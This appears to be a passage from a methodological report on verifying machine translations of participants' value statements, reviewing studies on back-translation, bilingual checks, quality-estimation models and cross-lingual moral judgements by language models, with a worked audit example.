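| B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

Speakers of language B answer one point higher than speakers of language A who hold the value equally strongly, perhaps because B's phrase for "very important" carries less force and people use it more readily. The phrase may be the correct translation, and back-translation may return "very important" every time. Researchers can still compare young and old people within B, and compare that difference with the one in A, but they can't compare the two languages' averages. In language C, even the differences between groups come out half as large as in A, so researchers can't compare those directly either.

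The Celsius and Kelvin scales fit He and van de Vijver's definition of metric equivalence better than their own example of miles and kilometres. A rise of ten degrees is the same on both temperature scales, but a reading of 20 on one is a different temperature from 20 on the other. Miles and kilometres are a slightly confusing example because they have the same zero and different units.

According to *Equivalence of survey data*, a paper on international marketing, researchers most often stop after establishing construct equivalence and part of measurement equivalence, so nobody should take score distributions from different countries at face value.

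A team can't run this test on a single open answer, which has no score and no companion questions. It could run the test on votes if participants in each language rate several statements about the same value. But acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, can distort votes. He and van de Vijver cite studies that found it more often among people of low socioeconomic status in collectivistic cultures. A statement may therefore get more agreement in one country than in another because people there are more likely to agree with any statement.

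The test also can't identify the cause of a failure. A poor translation can produce different values of a or b, but so can a difference in culture or in how people use the scale.

### Moral content in 50,000 translated posts

Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, found that machine translation damaged the moral content of texts much less than might be expected, given how easily value words change meaning. He had the language model Claude Sonnet translate 51,744 English posts from Reddit and Twitter into Polish. Trained annotators had already labelled the English posts according to moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

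Skórski trained classifiers to detect each concern, on the English posts and on the Polish translations, and compared their AUROC. This is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen post with the label than to one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Concern | Reddit, English | Reddit, Polish | Twitter, English | Twitter, Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
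| Care | 0.850 | 0.843 | 0.845 | 0.835 |
| Fairness | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Loyalty | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.806 | 0.792 |
| Authority | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.837 | 0.818 |
| Sanctity | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.813 | 0.802 |

The gaps are mostly 0.01 to 0.02. When Skórski split the posts by topic, the median gap was 0.018 and the largest was 0.047, for authority in tweets about All Lives Matter. The signal that a classifier picks up from thousands of posts was still there after translation, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to study moral language in a language without labelled texts.

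The gap between the classifiers is a net figure, so it doesn't show how much the scoring of individual posts changed. For authority on Twitter, suppose there are 1,000 pairs of posts, each with one post that has the label and one that doesn't. The English classifier would order 837 pairs correctly and the Polish one 818. That gap could mean that 19 pairs went from right to wrong and nothing else changed, or that 119 went from right to wrong and 100 from wrong to right.

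The classifiers can also adapt to a translator's habits. If Claude had consistently swapped the Polish words for "equality" and "equity", the Polish classifier would have learned to associate the swapped words with the fairness label, and its score might not have dropped. This resembles the swap that a round trip can't detect. Skórski also compared embeddings of the English and Polish posts and found an average similarity of 0.89, but such a comparison easily misses one changed word.

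A small gap means even less when the classifier didn't work on the original text. In a set of tweets from a hate-speech collection, the AUROC for care was 0.506 in English and 0.510 in Polish. Both scores are close to the 0.5 expected by chance, so the small gap between them is little evidence that translation preserved expressions of care.

Claude Sonnet also judged about 200 translations from each of the ten sets, so the judge came from the same line of models as the translator. It found no problem in 94.6% of them, minor problems such as softened tone in 3.9%, and errors, a category that includes reversed meanings, in 1.5%. In one of Skórski's own examples, someone asks in a post whether he was wrong to have been "sleeping with her". The Polish uses a much coarser verb, so the writer sounds cruder than he was. The post's moral label probably stays the same, but quoting the translation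 as his words would misrepresent him.

Skórski attributes the larger gap for authority to real differences in how Polish people express it. That is hard to accept on this evidence, because no Polish person wrote or labelled any of the posts. Claude produced the Polish wording, and people who read the English supplied the labels. Skórski suggests having Polish annotators label a sample, which could settle the matter. Until that happens, we can't tell from the study whether Polish readers would see the same moral concerns in the text.

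### What a returned word can show

Farid and colleagues did use back-translation, on single words. Their English dictionary gives each word a score for how strongly it signals each of the five moral concerns. They translated the word stems into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Spanish with SeamlessM4T, a translation model, and then back into English. An embedding model compared each returned word with the original, and native speakers checked the ambiguous or low-confidence ones. The average similarities were:

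| Language | Similarity of original and returned words |
|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.81 |
| Russian | 0.78 |
| Spanish | 0.76 |
| Chinese | 0.74 |
| Arabic | 0.68 |

A word that comes back unchanged shows that the translator pairs it with the same foreign word in both directions. This helps filter out nonsense, but it doesn't show which sense of the word was translated, and a word on its own has no sentence to make the sense clear. In a constructed example, the English "right", meant morally, can become the Spanish "derecha" and come back as "right". The match is perfect, but "derecha" means the direction or the political right, so the moral sense has been lost. Native speakers may well have caught such cases if something had marked them as doubtful, but a word that comes back unchanged gives little cause for doubt.

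A match also doesn't show that the word has the same moral weight in both languages. The dictionary's scores describe English words, and Farid and colleagues carried them over to the translations. If a word for obedience sounds warm in one language and servile in another, both words still get the English score.

The researchers used the dictionary to trace moral language in a model's explanations and found less of it in Hindi than in the other languages. The model may have reasoned in less moral terms in Hindi, or the translated stems may match fewer of the words that occur in ordinary Hindi sentences. Hindi had the highest similarity score of the five languages, but that score measures only how well the words returned to English, so it doesn't rule out the second explanation.

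### Different verdicts on the same story

The main subject of the study by Farid and colleagues was how language models judge moral questions in different languages. They gave 13 models dilemmas in six languages and compared the verdicts with people's, using the F1 score, where 1 means a perfect match. One collection needed no translation, since people had written and judged its dilemmas separately in each language:

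| Language | F1 score |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Translation can't explain these differences. Some of them may arise because the dilemmas are harder in some languages, since the collection has only 194 per language and they weren't translations of one another. But the gap between English and Hindi is large, and it should worry a team whose model labels Hindi statements directly.

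One of the translated dilemmas shows such a difference. A person stops exercising with a trainer because the trainer has overworked herself and is taking a break. The model accepted this as a reasonable explanation in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, but rejected it in Arabic on the grounds that the trainer could no longer train anyone effectively. In Hindi, the model's output contained no usable verdict, and a project that skips unusable outputs would lose that participant.

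Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separated two possible causes of such differences: the language of the story and the language in which the model writes its reasoning. They used 847 conflicts, translated into Chinese, from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 Chinese dilemmas translated into English.

As one check on the translations, Li and colleagues had two native Chinese speakers with fluent English read a random sample from both directions. The readers confirmed that the content and moral framing had survived, though the description of this check gives no sample size. The average embedding similarity was 0.71 for the Reddit stories and 0.79 for the Chinese ones. Li and colleagues argue that a low score doesn't necessarily mean a bad translation, and their examples support this. "Frenemy" was translated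 as the Chinese slang term "plastic sister", a good equivalent, yet the pair scored only 0.43.

In another example, the translation changed YouTube to Xiaohongshu, a Chinese platform. That change is harmless in a story about a family quarrel but would be a mistake in a project about how people use technology, so whether a translation is good enough depends partly on what the researchers want to know.

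Nine models then judged the stories in all four combinations of story language and reasoning language. On the Reddit stories, changing the story's language shifted the share of "behaved badly" verdicts by 3.5 percentage points on average, while changing the reasoning language shifted it by 7.2. The figures for the Chinese dilemmas were almost the same. Li and colleagues repeated the Reddit test with Google Translate and eight of the models and got 3.4 and 7.8, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one translator.

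These averages understate how much the individual verdicts changed. When the story stayed in one language and only the reasoning language changed, about 19% of the verdicts reversed. Many reversals went in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average, as with the classifier gaps in Polish.

The effect has several possible causes. The models were told to be a native speaker who thinks only in the given language, which may have made them play a role. Their Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as their English reasoning, and some models often ignored the instruction to reason in English. Whatever the cause, a team that instructs its sorting model in Korean for Korean statements and in English for English ones may create a difference between the two groups that doesn't exist among the participants.

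Li and colleagues also found that the models' moral priorities kept nearly the same order across conditions, while their overall severity changed. Language B in the earlier table shows a similar pattern. Comparisons within one condition may still be valid, but severity scores from different conditions can't be compared directly.

### From a correct translation to a wrong report

Back-translation tests only the translation, so a match is no evidence that the project then sorts, summarises and counts the statements correctly.

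Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to sorting in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*. They had 17 language models judge whether answers to questions about public issues expressed appropriate values, using 4,750 question-answer pairs in 14 languages. Accuracy varied considerably across languages and issues, and the models were better at judging an answer as a whole than at finding the specific fault in it. A sorting model may do better, because identifying a view is easier and less contested than deciding whether it is appropriate, but there is no reason to assume that it does equally well in every language.

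Here is a constructed example in which the translation is flawless. A project asks ten Germans whether an AI health assistant should tell the doctor when a user seems seriously ill. It translates their answers correctly, and all ten come back unchanged. A model then sorts them into "for", "against" and "unclear":

| Statement in correct English | Label | Accepts telling the doctor without the user's consent? |
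|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it could save lives." | For | Yes |
| "It should, because doctors can't see everything." | For | Yes |
| "Better once too often than once too seldom." | For | Yes |
| "Of course, that's what it's for." | For | Yes |
| "Yes, the sooner the better." | For | Yes |
| "In an emergency, yes." | For | In an emergency |
| "It should tell the doctor, but ask me first." | For | No |
| "Yes, if I have agreed beforehand." | For | No |
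| "No. What I tell it stays between us." | Against | No |
| "My mother lost her job when her diagnosis got out." | Unclear | Probably not |

Eight answers are for, one is against and one is unclear. If the project leaves out the unclear answer, it reports 89% support (8 of 9). A model that summarises the largest group might write that participants want an AI to inform doctors because this can save lives.

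The report is badly misleading, even though every pass was correct. Four of the ten people probably don't want the assistant to tell anyone without permission. The labels had no place for a condition, so the project counted two of the four as supporters. It dropped a third, the woman whose daughter or son told her story, because that answer never states an opinion. That left one objection in the count and none in the summary.

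Letting participants vote may not keep the minority's views in a summary. Suppose the ten participants vote on one another's statements. The six who accept disclosure without consent, at least in an emergency, vote for the first six statements, and the other four vote for the last four. Each of the first six statements then gets six votes, and each of the others gets four, so a summary of the five most popular statements contains nothing from 40% of the participants. Real votes would split less cleanly, since some of the six would surely also agree that the assistant should ask first.

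Counting can also turn uneven sorting into a difference between cultures. Let p be the share of participants who hold a view, t the share of their statements that the model recognises, and f the share of other statements to which it wrongly assigns the view. The project will report the share

pt + (1 − p)f

Suppose that 40% of participants in each of two languages want an AI to ask for consent, and that in both languages the model wrongly attributes this view to 5% of the other participants (f = 0.05). If the model recognises 90% of the statements expressing the view in one language and 60% in the other, the project will report that 39% and 27% of participants hold it. Readers would see a 12-point gap even though the view is equally common in both groups.

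## Which other checks catch what a round trip misses?

People who can't read a translation often translate it back, because most translation services let them do so with one click. Three experiments tested whether this helps English speakers improve or approve translations into a language they don't know.

### What back-translation does for its users

Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, asked 52 English speakers to write messages for web forms, such as a special request to a hotel. A system translated the messages into Czech or Estonian, and the participants could reword their English until they were satisfied. Sometimes they saw a back-translation, and sometimes other aids or none. With a back-translation, they were 0.6 points more confident on a five-point scale. But native speakers did not rate the translations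 significantly higher, and participants' confidence correlated only 0.14 with the rated quality.

Rewording sometimes worked. In one message, "I teach my son English" came out with the Czech word for an Englishman until the participant wrote "English language" instead. But when back-translation was the only aid, the translation matched participants' final English better than it had matched their earlier drafts (by 0.33 points), while the English moved away from the message they were supposed to send (by 0.24). A project that asked participants to reword their statements until the back-translation matched could end up with accurate translations of something they hadn't quite meant.

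Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, studied a decision with higher stakes. They showed 65 physicians 28 sentences from emergency-department discharge instructions, with Chinese translations by Google Translate, and asked them whether they would give each translation to a patient. The physicians first decided without help. Then 35 saw a back-translation, also by Google Translate, and the other 30 saw a label describing how much of the meaning had survived, from COMET-QE, a model that estimates translation quality.

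The researchers scored each decision by whether it was right and how confident the physician was. The average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the quality labels, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation, which wasn't a significant change. Yet back-translation was better at exposing dangerous errors. When a translation got the doses for two antibiotics wrong, 94% of the physicians who saw the back-translation rejected it, compared with 53% of those who saw the label. Of the nine translations that bilingual physicians had judged to carry at least a moderate clinical risk, COMET-QE labelled two as consistent with the original and another five as retaining most of its meaning.

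Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, analysed the decisions of 72 people about 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 information, half of them bad. This is the experiment that Oksanen cites in favour of back-translation. Each person decided whether a translation was safe to share with a neighbour, first without help and then with one of four aids:

- a back-translation
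- highlights on suspected errors
- a language model's short explanation of the translation's quality
- a table of questions, with answers taken from the original and from the back-translation

Back-translation raised people's accuracy from 60% to 72%, the largest gain. Explanations raised it from 63% to 69%, and Ki and colleagues don't report a significant difference between the two groups' final scores. People changed a right decision to a wrong one less often with back-translation (7% of decisions) than with explanations (13%). But almost all of that difference came from good translations, where people made this mistake 10 times with back-translation and 31 times with explanations. For bad translations, the counts were 16 and 17.

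The accuracies for good and bad translations give a miss rate and a false alarm rate for each aid. The last column applies the formula for errors among passes to a collection in which 10% of the translations are bad:

| Aid | Bad translations approved | Good translations rejected | Share of approved translations that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 27% | 6.9% |
| Error highlights | 45% | 25% | 6.3% |
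| Explanation | 32% | 29% | 4.8% |
| Back-translation | 38% | 20% | 5.0% |
| Question table | 31% | 15% | 3.9% |

Back-translation was therefore useful, but people who had one still approved more than a third of the bad translations.

The three experiments conflict less than they seem to. Zouhar and colleagues measured the quality of the final translation, and someone who suspects a translation is wrong may not know how to fix it. Most of the translations in their experiment were also already good. The other two experiments asked for a yes-or-no decision, and about half of their translations were bad.

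The two experiments also tested different kinds of errors. Ki and colleagues used errors that a language model had planted in human translations, so Google Translate had no particular tendency to reverse them on the way back. In the physicians' experiment, Google Translate translated in both directions, but many of its mistakes were too severe to disappear. Back-translation there mainly helped people reject bad translations, while the quality labels helped them accept good ones. Correct Chinese may have come back as awkward medical English. This would explain how the labels could do better on average and back-translation could do better on the most dangerous sentences.

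All three experiments tested outgoing text. Ki and colleagues note that back-translation would not suit people who can read only the translation, such as an English-speaking team with a list of answers translated from German.

### A bilingual reader

The most direct check is to have someone who knows both languages compare the original with the translation. This avoids the return step, though it can't detect later sorting errors or differences in what "democracy" means to people.

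Having bilingual people check the translations can be fairly cheap. Ki and colleagues recruited five bilingual people through Prolific to label the translations for their experiment. Each judged 40 sentence pairs in about 30 minutes for $8. At that rate, one reader could check 1,000 short statements in about 12.5 hours for $200, before the platform's fees. Professional translators would charge more.

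Bilingual readers don't always agree, though. Agreement among the five was only 0.449, where 1 is perfect, and agreement among the native speakers who rated the web-form messages was 0.47 for Czech and 0.48 for Estonian. Some of the disagreement may come from the question, since people can reasonably differ about whether a translation is "safe to share".

Large surveys give their outside verifiers narrower categories, such as added information or untranslated text. Harkness and colleagues report that some projects also have verifiers mark each problem as key or minor. A value project could ask readers whether the English changes who should act, whether the rule has exceptions or how strongly the person feels, and whether it drops a "not". When readers disagree, they can meet to discuss their ratings and settle on one, as the three bilingual physicians did in the study by Mehandru and colleagues.

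### Team translation and cognitive interviews

For questionnaires, many survey researchers prefer team translation. Behr and Zabal (2020), in *Documenting Survey Translation*, summarise its best-known form, TRAPD, which is named after its five steps:

1. Translation: two translators work independently.
2. Review: a reviewer meets the translators to reconcile their versions.
3. Adjudication: someone makes the final decisions.
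4. Pretesting: members of the target population try out the questions.
5. Documentation: the team records the versions, the difficulties and the reasons for its choices.

Comparing two translators' versions shows the team where it has a choice to make. If one translator renders "should not" as "sollte nicht" and the other as "darf nicht", the team has to discuss which is right. A round trip might turn both back into "should not", hiding the difference.

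Team discussion takes time. Behr and Zabal cite a Spanish translation of the National Survey of Family Growth, a US survey. Three translators each took a third of the text to save work, and their meetings to reconcile the 503 pages still lasted 21 hours. A project can do this for its questions or a short list of final statements, but hardly for thousands of answers. It could still have a team agree on English equivalents for recurring value words, such as "Mitbestimmung", and note what each equivalent leaves out. The best experimental support for team translation is still the trial by Epstein and colleagues, which favoured an expert committee.

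Researchers can pretest a translation with cognitive interviews, in which people explain how they understood a question. In the Spanish translation, for example, the team considered adding an older term for sexually transmitted diseases that has more negative connotations. Interviewees understood the modern term, so the team didn't need the older one.

Talking to respondents can also reveal problems that remain even when a translation is correct. Harkness and colleagues mention a survey on national identity in Germany, where debriefings showed that people had trouble with questions about taking pride in being German. "Stolz" is the right word for "pride", so a round trip would return "pride" and miss the problem. Of the checks discussed here, interviews are best suited to finding such differences in meaning.

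Researchers usually hold only a few interviews. One project that Behr and Zabal cite planned nine interviews for each of its Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese translations and later added five more for a revised Vietnamese version. If 10% of people misunderstand a term, the chance that at least one of nine interviewees does so is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. If 25% misunderstand it, the chance is 92%.

Interviews can also test participants' statements. A researcher could show a German statement to German speakers and its translation to English speakers, then ask both groups when the AI would be allowed to make an exception. If only the English speakers answer "never", the translation is probably too strong.

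### Asking the participant

The participant usually knows best what a statement was supposed to mean. Physicians use a related method called teach-back, in which patients explain what they have understood in their own words. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) mentions its use between physicians and patients who speak different languages. A value project would reverse the roles by restating what participants said and asking them to confirm the meaning.

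The restatement has to come from the English record, because one made from the German original would not test the English. But if a machine translates the English statement back into German, the project is only repeating the round trip, with the participant doing the comparison.

A safer method is to have a native speaker write a few standard questions in advance, such as "We have recorded your view as a rule without exceptions. Is that right?" The English record then determines only which question the participant sees. This would catch "must not" where the participant wrote "should not". It would also catch some sorting errors. For example, the participant who wanted an AI to inform her doctor "but ask me first" could object if the project had recorded her as accepting disclosure without consent.

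Asking participants to confirm a restatement of what they said adds perhaps half a minute per statement, and it has to happen while they are still online. Its main weakness is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever is presented. A project can measure this by showing some participants a deliberately wrong restatement and explaining the test afterwards. If 30 of 100 accept it, the check misses about 30% of mistakes of that kind. A project needs this measurement because none of the experiments described here tested confirmation on value statements.

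### Automatic quality estimation

Quality-estimation models such as COMET-QE compare the original directly with the translation, as a bilingual reader does. They need only computing time, so a project can run them on every statement.

Researchers compare such systems each year at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The 2026 task covers 21 language pairs. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) explains that it asks systems to mark errors, score sentences and identify sentences with no errors. The last of these is closest to what a value project needs. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes the two models Google entered in 2025, one for scores and the other for marking errors. The organisers of the 2025 task titled their findings "Linguistic Diversity is Challenging and References Still Help" (cited in *Pearmut*, 2026).

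Quality-estimation models can miss changes to small words. Oksanen cites a test in which a strong model missed removed negations and words replaced by their opposites. In a 2021 WMT task on critical errors, the best system for English to German had a correlation of only 0.55 with the correct answers. Newer systems may do better, but *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) still uses automatic scores only to measure overall quality, because they often misjudge whether a negation has survived. It uses a language model to check for that instead. According to this check, the tested models preserved negation accurately, though slightly less often than they kept positive sentences positive.

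A score also needs a threshold. Mehandru and colleagues set theirs using 125 sentences judged by a bilingual physician, but the labels were still wrong for some dangerous translations. Oksanen's trained checker, which also took both texts as input, raised many false alarms on real Finnish. A project therefore needs bilingual people to judge some translations in each language before it can interpret the scores.

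Highlighting errors may be more useful for participants' answers than the Spanish experiment suggests. In that experiment, highlights were the least helpful aid, but they marked Spanish words that its participants couldn't read. If answers were translated into English, the model would highlight English words, and the team could at least see which part of the statement was in doubt.

### Checks that ask questions

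AskQE tests whether a translation gives the same answers as the original. It works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts simple facts from the original, and a classifier removes any that the text doesn't support.
2. Another language model writes questions about these facts.
3. The same model answers each question twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation.
4. A formula compares the two sets of answers.

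If D measures the similarity between two answers to the same question and N is the number of questions, the score is

AskQE = (1/N) Σ D(answer from original, answer from back-translation)

AskQE still relies on a round trip. Ki and colleagues tried answering the questions directly from the foreign text, but this worked less well. They argue that a good back-translator is unlikely to mask errors and will at worst add new ones. Oksanen's fine-tuned back-translator is a counterexample to this hypothesis. If the return step restores a "should" that the translation lost, every question about the statement gets the right answer.

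The method does improve on simpler ones. Ki and colleagues used biomedical translations whose errors professional translators had marked, and simulated decisions to accept or reject each translation:

| Check | Decisions that agreed with the professionals' markings |
|---|---|
| AskQE, best version | 76% |
| Similarity of the original and the back-translation | 69% |
| xCOMET-QE, a quality-estimation model (better of two versions) | 64% |
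| MetricX-QE, a quality-estimation model | 60% |

The ordinary back-translation check also did better than both quality-estimation models here, so scoring the translation directly doesn't guarantee a better result. AskQE's average scores for the best and worst translations were close, at 0.74 and 0.69, which makes it hard to judge a single sentence from its score.

AskQE has trouble detecting changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small". Its questions about COVID-19 texts were mostly about quantities, definitions, causes and procedures, and fewer than 1% called for a judgement. A project checking value statements would need different questions, such as who should act, whether a statement is a rule or advice, and whether the person making it allows exceptions.

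A project could also skip back-translation by using fixed answer options. A model would read the German and choose between "rule", "advice" and "permission", then do the same with the English in a separate request. The options need to be this specific because the models that Park and colleagues tested put nearly all sentences with "must" or "should" in the same category. This version would need testing too, since answering from the foreign text was the weaker method in AskQE.

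### An audit of 1,000 statements

Suppose a project has English translations of 1,000 German statements and wants to know how much it can trust the translations that pass a round trip. The results in this example are invented.

A bilingual reader first goes through randomly chosen statements until she has confirmed 200 correct translations. The team keeps these and makes a copy of each with one planted error. It then runs all 400 through the round trip, with a back-translator other than the model that produced the English, and without telling the comparer which ones contain errors:

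| Planted change | Example | Missed out of 50 | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modality | "should" becomes "must" | 20 | 40% |
| Negation | "must not store my data" becomes "must store my data" | 4 | 8% |
| Strength | "sacred" becomes "important" | 26 | 52% |
| Attribution | "my doctor should overrule the AI" becomes "the AI should overrule my doctor" | 10 | 20% |

The flags on the 200 unchanged translations give the false alarm rate. If there are 30, it is 15%.

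With these results, the project could rely on the check to find most lost negations, but not to tell firm rules from advice. The overall miss rate of 30% isn't very informative, because real errors won't occur in four equal groups. The rates for each group are also rough, since with 20 misses out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 55%.

The reader should also check the planted errors. A language model checked 192 of Oksanen's planted errors and judged 7 invalid. Planted errors can't reveal habits that the two translators share, so the team also has to look for real errors among the items that passed.

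The team now runs the check on all 1,000 statements. Suppose it flags 180 and passes 820. The reader corrects the flagged translations where necessary, then reads a random 300 of those that passed. If a share p of the passes is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 is about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

If she finds no errors, the team can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the passes are wrong. Other results give other bounds:

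| Passed statements read | Errors found | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |

The 1% is slightly high here because 300 is a large part of 820. An exact calculation gives at most six wrong statements, or 0.7%.

The bound covers the passes as a whole, and the error rate may be much higher for a particular kind of statement. If only 30 of the 300 contain a negation and the reader finds no errors in those 30, the upper bound for statements with negations is 9.5%. The bound also assumes that she notices every error. The team can test this by planting errors in her list. If she finds 80% of them, the overall bound rises from 1% to about 1.2%.

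She reads at least 680 translations (200 before the planting, 180 flagged and 300 passed). At 45 seconds each, this takes 8.5 hours, compared with 12.5 hours for the whole collection. With only 1,000 statements, she might as well read them all. The audit is more useful for larger collections, because a sample of 300 gives nearly the same bound for 20,000 statements as for 1,000, though the number of flags will grow.

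### What to report for each language

Behr and Zabal write that published research often omits details of how a translation came about, so other researchers can't judge its quality. A value project should publish at least the following for each language:

- the number of statements, and the systems and versions that translated them, translated them back and compared them
- the miss rate for each kind of planted error and the false alarm rate, with the numbers behind them
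- how many statements the check flagged, and how many of those the project corrected or dropped
- how many passed statements bilingual readers checked, their qualifications and agreement, the errors they found and the resulting upper bound

Combined figures can hide poor translation in one language. If the passed statements are split equally among ten languages and readers find no errors in 300 of them, 30 per language, the upper bound on the error rate is 1% for the whole collection but 9.5% for each language. The project should also publish the original statements, where privacy allows, so that people who know a language can check the translations.

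### Languages without a bilingual reader

A project should first look for bilingual readers among its own participants, since some who wrote in Amharic, for example, may also read English well. A reader who knows Amharic and French may also help by comparing the original with a French translation of the English, although the extra translation can add errors.

If nobody who reads the language is available, the team can have two unrelated systems translate each statement into English and compare the two versions. If one has "must" and the other "should", at least one of them is probably wrong. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* uses disagreement between translations in this way, together with back-translation and language-model scores, but calibrates these signals on a sample that people have judged. Without such a sample, the team won't know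 how many errors the two systems share.

The team can also test whether a round trip can reveal a particular error. It takes an English translation with "should", makes a second version with "must", and translates both into Amharic. If the two Amharic texts are identical, which the team can see without reading Amharic, the check can't detect that change in that sentence. If they differ, the team learns less, because the difference may have nothing to do with the modal verb.

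None of this gives an upper bound on errors, so the project should label these translations as unverified and limit the claims it bases on them. It might still report that many Amharic speakers wrote about medical advice, since even a rough translation usually preserves the topic of a statement. But it shouldn't report that they want stricter rules than German speakers do.
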